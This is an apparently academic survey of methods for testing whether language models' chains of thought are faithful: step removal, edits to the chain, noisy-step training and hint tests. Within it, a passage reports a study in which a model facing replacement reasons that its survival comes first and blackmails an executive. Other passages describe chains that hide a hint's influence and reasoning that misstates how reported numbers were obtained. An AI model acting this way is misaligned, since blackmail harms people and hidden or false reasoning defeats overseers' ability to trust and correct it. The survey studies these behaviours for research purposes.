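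The researchers described how players combine results by fitting a model with a memory parameter, β. The fitted model multiplies the evidence so far by 1 − β before each new result. If β is zero, every result counts equally, as Bayes' rule requires. If β is 0.2, a result from ten rounds ago has about a tenth of its original weight. A negative β gives early results too much weight. With little reasoning, the open model gpt-oss-20b had a negative β, and in one game it still favoured button C after the evidence had shifted to A. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead gave too much weight to recent results. More reasoning brought β closer to zero in most models.

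### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Outside artificial tasks, nobody knows the correct likelihoods. Researchers can still ask whether a model's prior, likelihoods and posterior fit together. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, measured this by comparing two possibilities at a time. For example, the possibilities could be that someone's favourite author is Jane Austen or Charles Dickens, and the evidence that this person likes subtle irony. For possibilities *c*₁ and *c*₂ and evidence *x*, they compute

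expected update = log [ P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) ]

observed update = log [ P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

Each probability is the one the model assigns to the words in question in a separate run. Bayes' rule requires the two updates to be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 comparisons.

The coefficient was positive for every model and generally rose with size. It was 0.477 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion parameters. Across models, it correlated with the logarithm of parameter count at 0.906. Imran and colleagues mention an earlier study that found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggest that the error-based measure used in that study penalised confident models.

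The updates were too small, which is compatible with a high correlation. Even for that Qwen model, the observed updates rose by only 0.482 for each unit of expected update, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 would typically have multiplied them by about 3. The shortfall was greater for less likely evidence texts, so it may come partly from using the probability of an exact wording to measure the evidence.

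The separate runs may also lower the coefficient. Filbry and colleagues found that probabilities from separate conversations often contradicted one another. For example, in one conversation Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date. In another, it gave an 88% chance that China would not. Such contradictions were much rarer when the model answered both questions in the same conversation.

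In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude stated posteriors that were roughly what Bayes' rule gives from their own priors and likelihoods. But in 99.0% of GPT-4o's cases and 95.6% of Claude's, the likelihood ratio was infinite because the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Any prior short of complete certainty then leads to the same posterior, so these cases hardly test whether the models combine priors with evidence.

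Another test uses irrelevant text, which has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so should leave confidence unchanged. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant text lowered models' confidence and accuracy.

### Whether a language model can have evidence

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that Bayesian updating is not yet a standard that applies to language models. People get evidence by perceiving the world or from what others tell them. Language models don't perceive anything, so it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. Developers can change what a model believes by training it further or editing its weights, but such a change is made from outside and is not a rational response by the model.

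They do think that other standards can apply to a model that developers have trained to be truthful. Such a model should not hold contradictory beliefs, and its degrees of belief at any one time should obey the laws of probability. These standards do not apply to a model trained only to predict text, because the text it learned from is full of contradictions. Imran and colleagues tested only models of this second kind, so on this view the models' scores describe a pattern in their predictions and not how rational they are.

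The tasks in this section are a partial reply. Hofweber and colleagues discuss changes to a model's weights, but in these tasks the weights stay fixed and the evidence is in the prompt. The colour of a button depends on which button is biased, so it is evidence in the ordinary statistical sense. The model also chooses which button to press, much as an experimenter would. Some models come close to using the result correctly.

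But this doesn't show that a model has beliefs it ought to revise, since a spreadsheet can also compute a correct posterior. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises the related concern that a model could represent whether statements are true without having degrees of confidence in them. Betz and Richardson, however, argue in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, from experiments with specially trained models, that suitable training can give a model coherent degrees of belief, which it then revises rationally in response to new evidence.

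### Computing a posterior in writing

Whichever side is right, a model that computes a posterior in a chain of thought is not necessarily updating its belief at each step. In the Xylocorein example, the evidence was the measurement, which was already in the prompt. Gemma-4-31B's statement that the density for Xylocorein was 0.354 was an intermediate result in the calculation, not further evidence for Xylocorein. After reaching the correct posterior, the model checked its arithmetic for thousands of tokens, which gave it no reason to change its belief further.

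Comparing results with reasoning on and off shows that the chain as a whole helps, but not which lines the final answer depends on or whether it depends on their content. Gemini's invented simulation is a reason for caution, because its reasoning described a procedure that could not have produced the reported numbers. Guiomar and colleagues inferred how models combined evidence only from the buttons the models chose, and did not analyse the text of the chains.

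One could test whether Gemma's answer depends on the written densities by changing the 0.354 to 0.0354 and letting the model continue. If the model uses the altered figure, its probability for Xylocorein should fall to about 74%. If the probability stays at 96.7%, either the model has corrected the error or the answer doesn't come from that line.

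## Removing or altering steps to see whether the answer changes

A general method is to alter the written steps, leave the question unchanged, and see whether the answer changes. Changing 0.354 to 0.0354 in Gemma's chain would be one example. Lanham and colleagues set out the main versions of this method in 2023. All of them measure the effect on the model's answer A, so a step can have a large effect whether it moves A towards the correct answer or away from it.

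### The four original tests

Each test looks for one way in which a chain could fail to describe how the model reached its answer.

- **Cutting the chain short.** The researchers kept only the first part of a chain, from no sentences to all of them, and made the model answer at once. If the answer is the same at every cut, the later sentences didn't produce it.
- **Planting a mistake.** A second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the first model wrote the rest of the chain from there, as in the example about televisions. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring the chain.
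- **Filler.** The researchers replaced the whole chain with a string of dots. If the dots improved accuracy, the benefit of a chain could come from extra computation that its words don't reveal.
- **Paraphrasing.** A model that hadn't seen the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued from the new wording. If accuracy fell, the first wording might have carried hidden information.

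The dots didn't raise accuracy on the eight tasks, and rewording left it nearly unchanged on almost all of them. The results of the first two tests varied widely:

| Task | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
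| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The effect of cutting the chain is roughly how often the answer differs from the one after the full chain, averaged over all positions of the cut. The effect of mistakes is averaged in the same way over the positions of the mistake. In the bottom three tasks, the chain changed the model's initial answer less than 10% of the time, and in AQuA more than 60%.

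A chain can influence the answer without improving it. On LogiQA, the chains had the second-largest effect on the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag they lowered accuracy.

Mistakes had a larger effect than cuts on every task, but part of the difference may come from resampling the rest of the chain. If 80% of the continuations from a given sentence end in answer B and 20% in answer C, two independent continuations will disagree 32% of the time, even without a planted mistake.

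The researchers also measured how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with a chain of thought than without one. On seven of the eight tasks, this happened more often in a model with 13 billion parameters than in one with 175 billion. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, the chain mattered less for larger models and easier sums, probably because a more capable model can often find the answer without writing anything down. The smallest models didn't fit the pattern on most tasks, probably because they were too weak to benefit from a chain at all.

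These models predate the training that now teaches models to reason at length, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent record of how their model reached its answers, so they couldn't check whether the tests were accurate.

### Confidence after each step

A model's confidence in an answer can change even when the answer stays the same. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore made eight open models answer after every reasoning step and recorded the probability each model gave to its final answer at that point. The multiple-choice questions covered everyday knowledge, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science, among other subjects.

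Some of the models were only instruction-tuned. Others were reasoning models, which were also trained with reinforcement learning that rewards chains that lead to good answers. The rest were distilled from a stronger reasoning model. The distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, the instruction-tuned models in 25% and the reasoning models in 24%. When the reasoning models changed an answer, they corrected a mistake more often than the instruction-tuned models did.

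The instruction-tuned models' confidence usually stayed flat, except on the hardest science questions, while the distilled models' confidence rose, often sharply and at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpret this late rise as a sign that the model needed the entire chain.

The last step of a chain often states the answer, and a model that has to answer immediately can copy it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how little such a sentence may contribute. In one experiment, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered no 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had a minuscule effect when measured with rollouts, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Forcing the model to answer immediately would probably have made the sentence seem much more important.

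The 65% may also overstate how much the distilled models depend on their chains. They were trained to write a long chain before answering, so they may do unusually badly without one. Consistent with this, they started out less certain than the other models.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is post-hoc, since a model might consider an alternative, reject it and keep its first answer. Reasoning can also influence the answer without being faithful. In prompts with a planted hint, some distilled models' chains moved steadily towards the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

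### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including commercial ones whose internal workings are not public. They define necessity as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the share of steps that, shown alone with the question, lead to the same answer. They regard high necessity with low sufficiency as the mark of genuine reasoning.

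These are some of their results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for school arithmetic:

| Model | Reviews, necessity | Reviews, sufficiency | Arithmetic, necessity | Arithmetic, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
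| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Most general-purpose models scored below 18% on both tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks in the full study, and 24% on the sixth, medical questions. Asking a model to explain why each step was necessary hardly helped. In DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised necessity from 14.1% to 15.4%.

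The high sufficiency figures are only weak evidence about the steps, because the question is still in the prompt. For a review that called a film "very, very slow", each of GPT-5.4's five steps was sufficient for the answer "negative". An irrelevant sentence would probably have been sufficient too, since the model could read the review.

The figures for o4-mini are hard to believe for the same reason. Given the review and one step, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, although guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. Shuffling the sentences changed 91% of its answers. Perhaps most of its replies to the edited prompts contained no answer that the researchers' program could read, for example because they hit a length limit. A missing answer would count as a changed one and raise necessity. An error of this kind inflated Claude's necessity on the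 news-topic task, which fell from 73% to 3.5% when Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that read the answers.

Basu and Chakraborty attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning, but their evidence is weak. The two DeepSeek-R1 models in their study are distilled, so they learned by imitating a model trained with reinforcement learning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models relied on their chains far more than reasoning models did. Basu and Chakraborty also count Grok-4's reasoning mode as evidence that a model without such training ignores its steps. But xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, and Basu and Chakraborty classified it by its behaviour, which makes the argument circular.

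### Why removing a used step may change nothing

Suppose a chain about the triangle contains two sentences that each give the third side as 13 cm. The probability that the model answers 30 cm might then depend on which of them are present:

| Sentences present | Probability of 30 cm |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Only the first | 0.95 |
| Only the second | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Removing either sentence alone doesn't change the probability, so each has zero necessity, but removing both lowers it by 0.65. The medical example also had a restated step, and multiplying separate likelihood ratios counted the repeated finding twice. Here, removing one sentence at a time doesn't count it at all.

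A removal test detects only the information a step adds about the answer beyond all the other steps. If two identical steps settle a question with two equally likely answers, they provide 1 bit together, but each provides 0 bits once the other is known. One remedy is to add the steps in every possible order and average each step's effect, which gives the two sentences 0.325 apiece. But this means testing every subset of the steps. A chain of ten steps has 1,024 subsets, and long chains have hundreds of steps.

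Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this explanation with a calculation. If a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, they argue, removing one step can disrupt at most one route in *k*, so

necessity ≤ 1/k

They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible for judging a film review. But the inequality is *k* ≤ 1/necessity, which allows *at most* 1,000 routes. The triangle example shows that two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero.

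Removing the whole chain avoids the problem of steps repeating one another. When DeepSeek-V3.2 judged reviews, the chain lowered its accuracy by one point, so it evidently didn't need the steps for that task. In arithmetic, the chain raised its accuracy by 55 points, yet the necessity of single steps was only 4%. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding" and infer that the content of the steps doesn't matter. Repetition explains the pattern at least as well, because a worked solution carries each result into the next line and usually ends by stating the answer, so deleting one line leaves the model enough to copy from.

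The accuracy gains behind this category may also contain errors. Without a chain, Kimi-K2.5 got only 3% of the reviews right, and none when the format instructions were stricter. Random guessing would get about half right, so the model probably gave no readable answer.

In reviews written for the experiment, necessity rose when the clues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". For three models that otherwise seemed to ignore their steps, it was 3–18% with a single clue and 28–35% with conflicting clues. This fits the idea that agreeing clues can replace one another. Another possible explanation is that a mixed review leaves a model so undecided that any edit changes its answer.

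A model can also recover from an altered step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of nine open reasoning models at five points and sampled eight continuations from each. They inserted wrong steps and invented facts, replaced steps with paragraphs from Wikipedia, and mixed random characters into the text. On problems that all nine models had originally solved, most continuations usually still reached the correct answer. The models often wrote a phrase such as "wait" and rechecked their work, and noise could more than triple the length of the chain. The altered text clearly affected the models' reasoning, even though the answer stayed the same.

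Deleted content may also come back. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to replace it, and could blackmail him over an affair. When they removed a sentence and let the model continue, it often wrote the same idea later, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer returned. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects. When sentences were removed only once, every kind had appeared roughly equally important.

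If changing or removing a sentence doesn't change the answer, that is evidence only that the answer didn't depend on that sentence, given everything else the model could read or write again. To conclude that the model didn't use the information in the sentence, an experimenter has to remove every copy of that information, prevent the model from rederiving it, and still find that the answer doesn't change.

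### Text that the model would not have written

An edit can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the step's meaning. A sentence written by a person or another model may be one the tested model would almost never produce at that point. Its reaction to such a sentence may not show how it uses its own reasoning steps.

Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. These sentences barely changed the blackmail rate. They then had the model write many sentences at the same point and used those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Naturalness may not fully explain the difference, since a sentence the model writes for that exact point can also be more specific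 than "Actually, I'm not sure about this."

In mathematics, the pattern was partly reversed:

| Inserted sentence | No visible effect, blackmail | No visible effect, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| Written by the model at that point | 11.4% | 32.3% |

These figures cover only the text immediately after the insertion. They suggest that no single correction would work for all unnatural edits, because such edits can make a step seem less influential than it is in one setting and more influential than it is in another.

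Rewording has also had different effects in different models. Both Lanham and colleagues and von Recum and colleagues kept the meaning of the reasoning, but accuracy stayed almost unchanged in the first experiment and fell in the second. In the second, the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt and the chains became shorter. The 2023 model that Lanham and colleagues tested wrote about four sentences per question, and its reasoning probably contained little self-checking for the paraphrases to remove.

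Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent models detected edits with only very modest accuracy, and were about as good with other models' chains as with their own. That makes deliberate resistance to tampering a less likely explanation. But a model can continue differently after an odd sentence even if it can't report that the sentence was changed.

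A large effect therefore shows that the answer responds to the text at that point. The evidence that the model uses the step's content is stronger if the answer changes in the way the new content implies. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which follows from the altered number. A change to an arbitrary answer could just mean that the edit confused the model. Neither kind of change shows that the chain mentions everything else that influenced the answer.

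### Steps that look important

Experimenters can avoid unnatural text by editing nothing. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, let a model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. They define the importance of the step as the change in the probability of the final answer that the original chain reached:

importance = P(same answer, after the step) − P(same answer, before the step)

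They call a step consequential if they can be confident that it changes this probability by more than 0.1. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first remark did not change the probability, but the second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

On mathematics problems, consequential steps made up only about 2% of the steps from a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. They were more common on harder problems.

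The researchers then asked other language models to pick out these consequential steps by reading the question, the correct answer and the full chain. The best judge scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the rollouts. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on chains that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in incorrect chains, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. The consequential step in an incorrect chain is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

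All the judges were language models, so the results don't directly measure how well people would do. But they show that a step's wording is a poor guide to whether the outcome changed at that step. This matters for methods that have a judge reward individual steps or look for where a chain went wrong.

But such a mismatch doesn't show that the model ignored the steps the judges considered important. Du and colleagues point out that a logically necessary step can have an importance of zero. If a model always works out that the third side of the triangle is 13 cm, the probability that it answers 30 cm is the same before and after that step. Their measure detects where the outcome was still open, and a step the model was bound to write can't change the probability of any outcome.

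They derive a formula that relates this measure to the question of what would have happened without the step. If the model writes the step with probability π, the difference between writing it and writing something else is

importance / (1 − π)

For example, suppose a model writes a certain step 90% of the time and then reaches its final answer with probability 0.95. If it writes anything else, the probability is 0.45. Before the step, the probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The step's importance is only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, too small to count as consequential, even though the probability is 0.5 higher with the step than without it.

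With reasoning mode on, a correct answer was likely from the first step in 61% of chains, up from 24%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model effectively solves more problems before it begins its response. But their rollouts let the model finish its reasoning, so a high probability at the start may only mean that the model can reliably work out the answer in writing.

### Dependence between steps

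A step can also affect later steps without affecting the answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, use a language model to identify the "support" of each step, meaning a smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to derive it from the question. They then divide the model's actual dependence on the earlier text into two parts. For a question *x* and a step *sᵢ*,

I(sᵢ; earlier steps | x) = I(sᵢ; support | x) + I(sᵢ; other earlier steps | x, support)

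This is the chain rule of mutual information. The second term is dependence that the written logic doesn't explain. The chain's unfaithfulness is that term's share of the total, summed over the steps and the answer. Its inefficiency is the share of the total from steps that don't lead to the answer. The first term handles repetition better than a removal test does. If either of two identical sentences would support the answer, the method gives full credit to one of them.

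When a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered competition mathematics problems, unfaithfulness averaged 17.7% and inefficiency 35.6%. An instruction to avoid redundant reasoning lowered inefficiency to 17.7%, and an instruction to elaborate on steps that led nowhere raised it to 48.5%. Secretly giving the model an outline of the solution raised unfaithfulness only to 18.9% on the mathematics problems, but from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that combine facts from several documents. Some of the original unfaithfulness on the mathematics problems is probably harmless, because a step also takes its notation and format from text that doesn't logically support it.

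Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right. Removing all the steps that led nowhere and asking for the answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations.

In another experiment, similar deletions improved accuracy. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) describes cutting failed attempts out of partial chains and sampling eight continuations of each. The continuations were more accurate than when the failed attempt was left in, even if the model had already abandoned it. This is compatible with the result from Liu and colleagues, who asked only for a final answer after the rest of the chain, which already contained the steps that supported it. With the partial chains, the model still had to finish solving the problem, and a failed attempt in its context could lead it back to the same mistake.

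## Small models trained to follow a step or skip it

If a large model gives the same answer after someone alters a step, it may have ignored the step or corrected it, and there is no independent record of which it did. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* reduces this problem by training small transformers from scratch on artificial data. The researchers know the true chain for every question and control how often the training data contain errors. Depending on the errors, the models learned to use the written step or to ignore it.

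### The task

Each training example is a line of arithmetic with three parts, a prompt e₁, a step e₂ and a solution e₃:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, and 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. The step does the multiplication, and the solution does the remaining addition or subtraction.

The researchers then added noise. With probability ε₁, they replaced one of the two multiplied numbers in the prompt with a random number. With probability ε₂, they replaced the first number in the step. The solution was always the right answer to the original expression. A line with a bad step might read 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96, and one with a bad prompt might read 2 × 40 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The prompt and the step therefore each provide separate, fallible evidence about the solution.

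Most of the models had three layers. Each trained on two million lines, which it went through about 16 times.

### Two definitions of faithfulness

A chain is faithful under the consistency-based definition if its step and solution both match the true ones. The intervention-based definition also requires the model to compute the solution from the step, so that if someone changes the step, the solution changes to whatever follows from the new one.

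Suppose that two models both complete the prompt 2 × 9 − 19 correctly, and a researcher then changes the 18 in the step to 50:

| Step | Model that uses the step | Model that skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 19, as written | 96 | 96 |
| 50 − 19, as altered | 31 | 96 |

The first model uses what the paper calls stepwise reasoning. The second works out the solution directly from the prompt, which the paper calls skip-step reasoning. If each model reasons in its own way on every prompt, both are perfectly faithful by the first definition, but only the stepwise model is faithful by the second definition.

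If the training data contain no noise, both rules predict every line perfectly, so the data give a model no reason to prefer either.

The study uses one main measure for each definition. The first is how often the solution is right when the model has written a wrong step. (Models write wrong steps because they learn to imitate the noise.) The second is how often the most likely solution stays the same after a random change to the step. Both are close to 0 for a stepwise model and close to 1 for a skip-step model.

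### The effect of noise and training time

With noise-free data, both measures ended near 0, so the models had learned to use the step. The researchers also tried four levels of prompt noise, from 1% to 50%, and levels of step noise from 0.1% to 90%. At each level of prompt noise, both measures stayed near 0 until the step noise reached a threshold, and then rose sharply. The paper doesn't give values for the thresholds, which appear only as bends in its curves, but it says they are higher than the prompt noise. For 1% prompt noise, the threshold must be below 10%, because a model trained with 10% step noise ended up skipping the step.

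That model went through four phases. In the first 1,000 training updates, it learned the format. It then reasoned stepwise, with an accuracy of about 90%, because one step in ten was wrong. In the third, mixed phase, it gave the solution if the prompt and the step led to the same one, and otherwise spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Finally, it switched to skip-step reasoning, and its accuracy rose to about 99%.

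Accuracy didn't improve in the mixed phase, and the model's uncertainty about the solution went up. But its training error fell. The reason is visible in a calculation for idealised models, where the penalty is −log₂ of the probability given to the right solution:

| Rule | Accuracy | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 90% | 1.13 bits |
| Mixed | 89% | 0.72 bits |
| Skip-step | 99% | 0.15 bits |

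The stepwise and skip-step models here are as confident as their accuracy warrants. The stepwise model incurs a large penalty whenever the step is wrong, because it cannot detect the error. The mixed model detects the conflict and gives a less confident answer. The researchers see this as an early form of self-verification, and found that the network's internal activity differed most between consistent and inconsistent chains during this phase.

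The mixed phase also complicates the main result, because some of the models that look faithful on these two measures may not be reasoning stepwise. A mixed model's top answer nearly always changes when someone alters the step, because the altered step conflicts with the prompt and the model no longer gives any number a higher probability than the rest. Both measures are close to 0 for mixed reasoning as well as for stepwise reasoning. With 10% noise in both the prompt and the step, which is below the threshold the paper describes, the model ended in the mixed mode. Separate measurements that compare the model's probabilities with those of each rule do distinguish mixed from stepwise reasoning.

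More training generally pushed models towards skipping the step, but the timing was unpredictable. When the researchers drew three training sets from the same distribution, the transitions came at different times, and some models even ended in different modes. A five-layer model went from stepwise to skip-step reasoning between 5,000 and 10,000 updates with no visible rise in uncertainty. The rise reappeared when the arithmetic was modulo 113 instead of 97.

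### Why the models preferred the step

The researchers attribute the preference for stepwise reasoning to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn a simple rule before a complicated one that fits about equally well. Getting the solution from the step takes one operation, while getting it from the prompt takes two.

Two experiments tested this. The first made the prompt harder, using expressions of the form (a + b) × c − d, and left the step with a single operation. Models then began to skip the step only at higher noise levels. The second reversed the order of the prompt and the step in noise-free data. The model still computed the solution from the simpler expression, even though that expression now came first, so it wasn't just using the most recent text.

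A third experiment, on shortcuts, is less convincing. It used expressions of the form (a − b) × c, modulo 38, in which some values of *c* limit the possible solutions. If *c* is 0, for example, the solution is always 0. On prompts where *c* was 0, 2 or 19, changing the step had less effect on the model's predictions, and the researchers concluded that the model was bypassing the step. But for these prompts, a different step often leads to the same solution. Even a model that always followed the step would give the same solution after about 52% of random changes to the step on these prompts, compared with 8% over all prompts, so the smaller effect is not good evidence that the model skipped the step.

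### How much weight a noisy step deserves

The results make sense if the step is treated as evidence whose weight depends on its reliability. Suppose that the prompt and the step lead to different solutions, with 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise. Either the prompt is intact and the step is wrong, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, or the step is intact and the prompt is wrong, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The odds in favour of the prompt are 11 to 1. In general they are

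(1 − ε₁) ε₂ / [ ε₁ (1 − ε₂) ]

There is also a small chance that both are wrong. The approximate Bayesian probabilities after a disagreement, for the three noise settings that the paper follows in detail, are:

| Prompt noise | Step noise | Prompt's solution | Step's solution | Some other number | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 8% | 1% | Skip-step |
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 47% | 5% | Mixed |
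| 10% | 1% | 8% | 91% | 1% | Stepwise |

In the first row, a model that always follows the prompt predicts nearly as well as possible. Its chain is unfaithful because the steps in its training data were unreliable.

This Bayesian reading is an inference from the results, not the paper's conclusion. The paper describes the prompt and the step as competing signals for reducing the training error, but doesn't calculate how much weight each should get. It measures how far each model's predictions are from the best possible ones given both the prompt and the step. This distance shrank towards zero in the first and third settings, but not in the second.

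This result is expected, because the best possible predictor is Bayesian, as in Hu and colleagues' analysis of worked examples. Training is not guaranteed to find that predictor, but it can come close. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known posteriors, and the transformers matched those posteriors almost exactly.

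The arithmetic models departed from the Bayesian answer in two ways. When the prompt and the step were equally noisy and disagreed, the model spread its probability over all 97 numbers instead of dividing most of it between the two they indicated. The researchers suggest that training got stuck at this solution. The models also switched to the prompt too late. A Bayesian would favour the prompt as soon as the step became the noisier of the two, but the models switched only at a higher noise level. Simplicity bias would explain the delay. In noise-free data the prompt and the step never disagree, so Bayes' rule gives no reason to follow one over the other, and which one the model follows depends only on which is simpler.

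In the training data, each step came from the original expression, before noise was added, so it could reveal that the prompt was wrong. A step the model writes itself comes only from the prompt, so it can't reveal this. A stepwise model still bases its answer on that step, even when it has written a wrong number by imitating the noise. A skip-step model recovers from such errors, so it is more accurate in this setting, though less faithful.

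### Larger models and other kinds of training

In the arithmetic task, the bad steps were still a minority in most settings. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) made every step useless for one group of models. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes, then tested them on new mazes of the same type. Models trained only on mazes and their paths were right 10.0% of the time. Models that also saw a log of how a standard search algorithm had solved each maze were right 79.9% of the time, and those given logs from different mazes were right 83.3% of the time.

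A log from another maze gives no evidence about the path, so the third group must have found its paths from the maze itself. It is unclear why writing an irrelevant log helps so much. The researchers suspect the benefit comes from a consistent pattern in the training data, since accuracy dipped when only some of the logs came from other mazes. They didn't alter the logs at test time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models trained on correct logs used them to find the path.

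Pretrained models also tolerate errors in the reasoning steps they are trained on. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model further on worked mathematics problems. When they deleted or falsified one step in half of the solutions, its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 79.2% to 75.7%. The model may still have relied on its steps and learned to write good ones, or it may have learned to rely on them less. We can't tell which from accuracy alone, and the model in the arithmetic task became more accurate when it began to skip the step.

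The arithmetic study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is now a standard part of training models to reason. Valmeekam and colleagues applied it to their maze models. In one model trained on correct logs, it raised accuracy on one type of maze from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. In another, nearly all the logs stayed valid, though even when a log is valid, the model may not have used it to find the path.

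We can learn little about large language models from the thresholds themselves. The noise in the arithmetic task is random and has a fixed rate, whereas errors in ordinary text follow patterns and are more common in some sources than in others. A large model might learn to rely on steps that look like a textbook's and give less weight to those that look like a guess, so no single weight would describe its use of steps. The task also has only one step, and even a three-layer network can solve it without that step. On a problem too long for a single pass through the network, a model may be unable to skip the steps, however noisy they are. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that in large models, too, the influence of the written steps depends on how difficult the task is.

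Zhong (2026), a co-author of the study, proposes in *emergent reasoning* that training on reasoning with few errors may turn a model that matches patterns into one that uses its steps, but has not tested this outside the arithmetic task. Zhong also warns that long training on written solutions may make chains less faithful. One could test both ideas by training a pretrained model for different lengths of time on reasoning with different error rates, then measuring its accuracy and checking whether altering its steps changes its answers.

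## Hints that sway the answer but go unmentioned

Another way to test a chain of thought is to change the question instead of the steps. The experimenter adds a cue that points to one option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and sees whether the model's answer changes to B. If it does, the cue was probably one of the causes, so a chain that never mentions the professor probably omits part of the reason for the answer.

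### How the test works

The model answers each question with and without the cue. The experimenter keeps only the cases in which the answer switches to the cued option, then calculates the share in which the chain of thought mentions the cue. Researchers usually call this share the faithfulness rate, although it only measures how often the chain mentions one known influence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a cue to a wrong option. It already preferred the cued option on 10 of them, keeps its own answer on 58, switches to the cued option on 30 and switches to some other option on 2. If the chain of thought mentions the cue in 12 of the 30 cases where the model switches to the cued option, the rate of mention is 12/30, or 40%.

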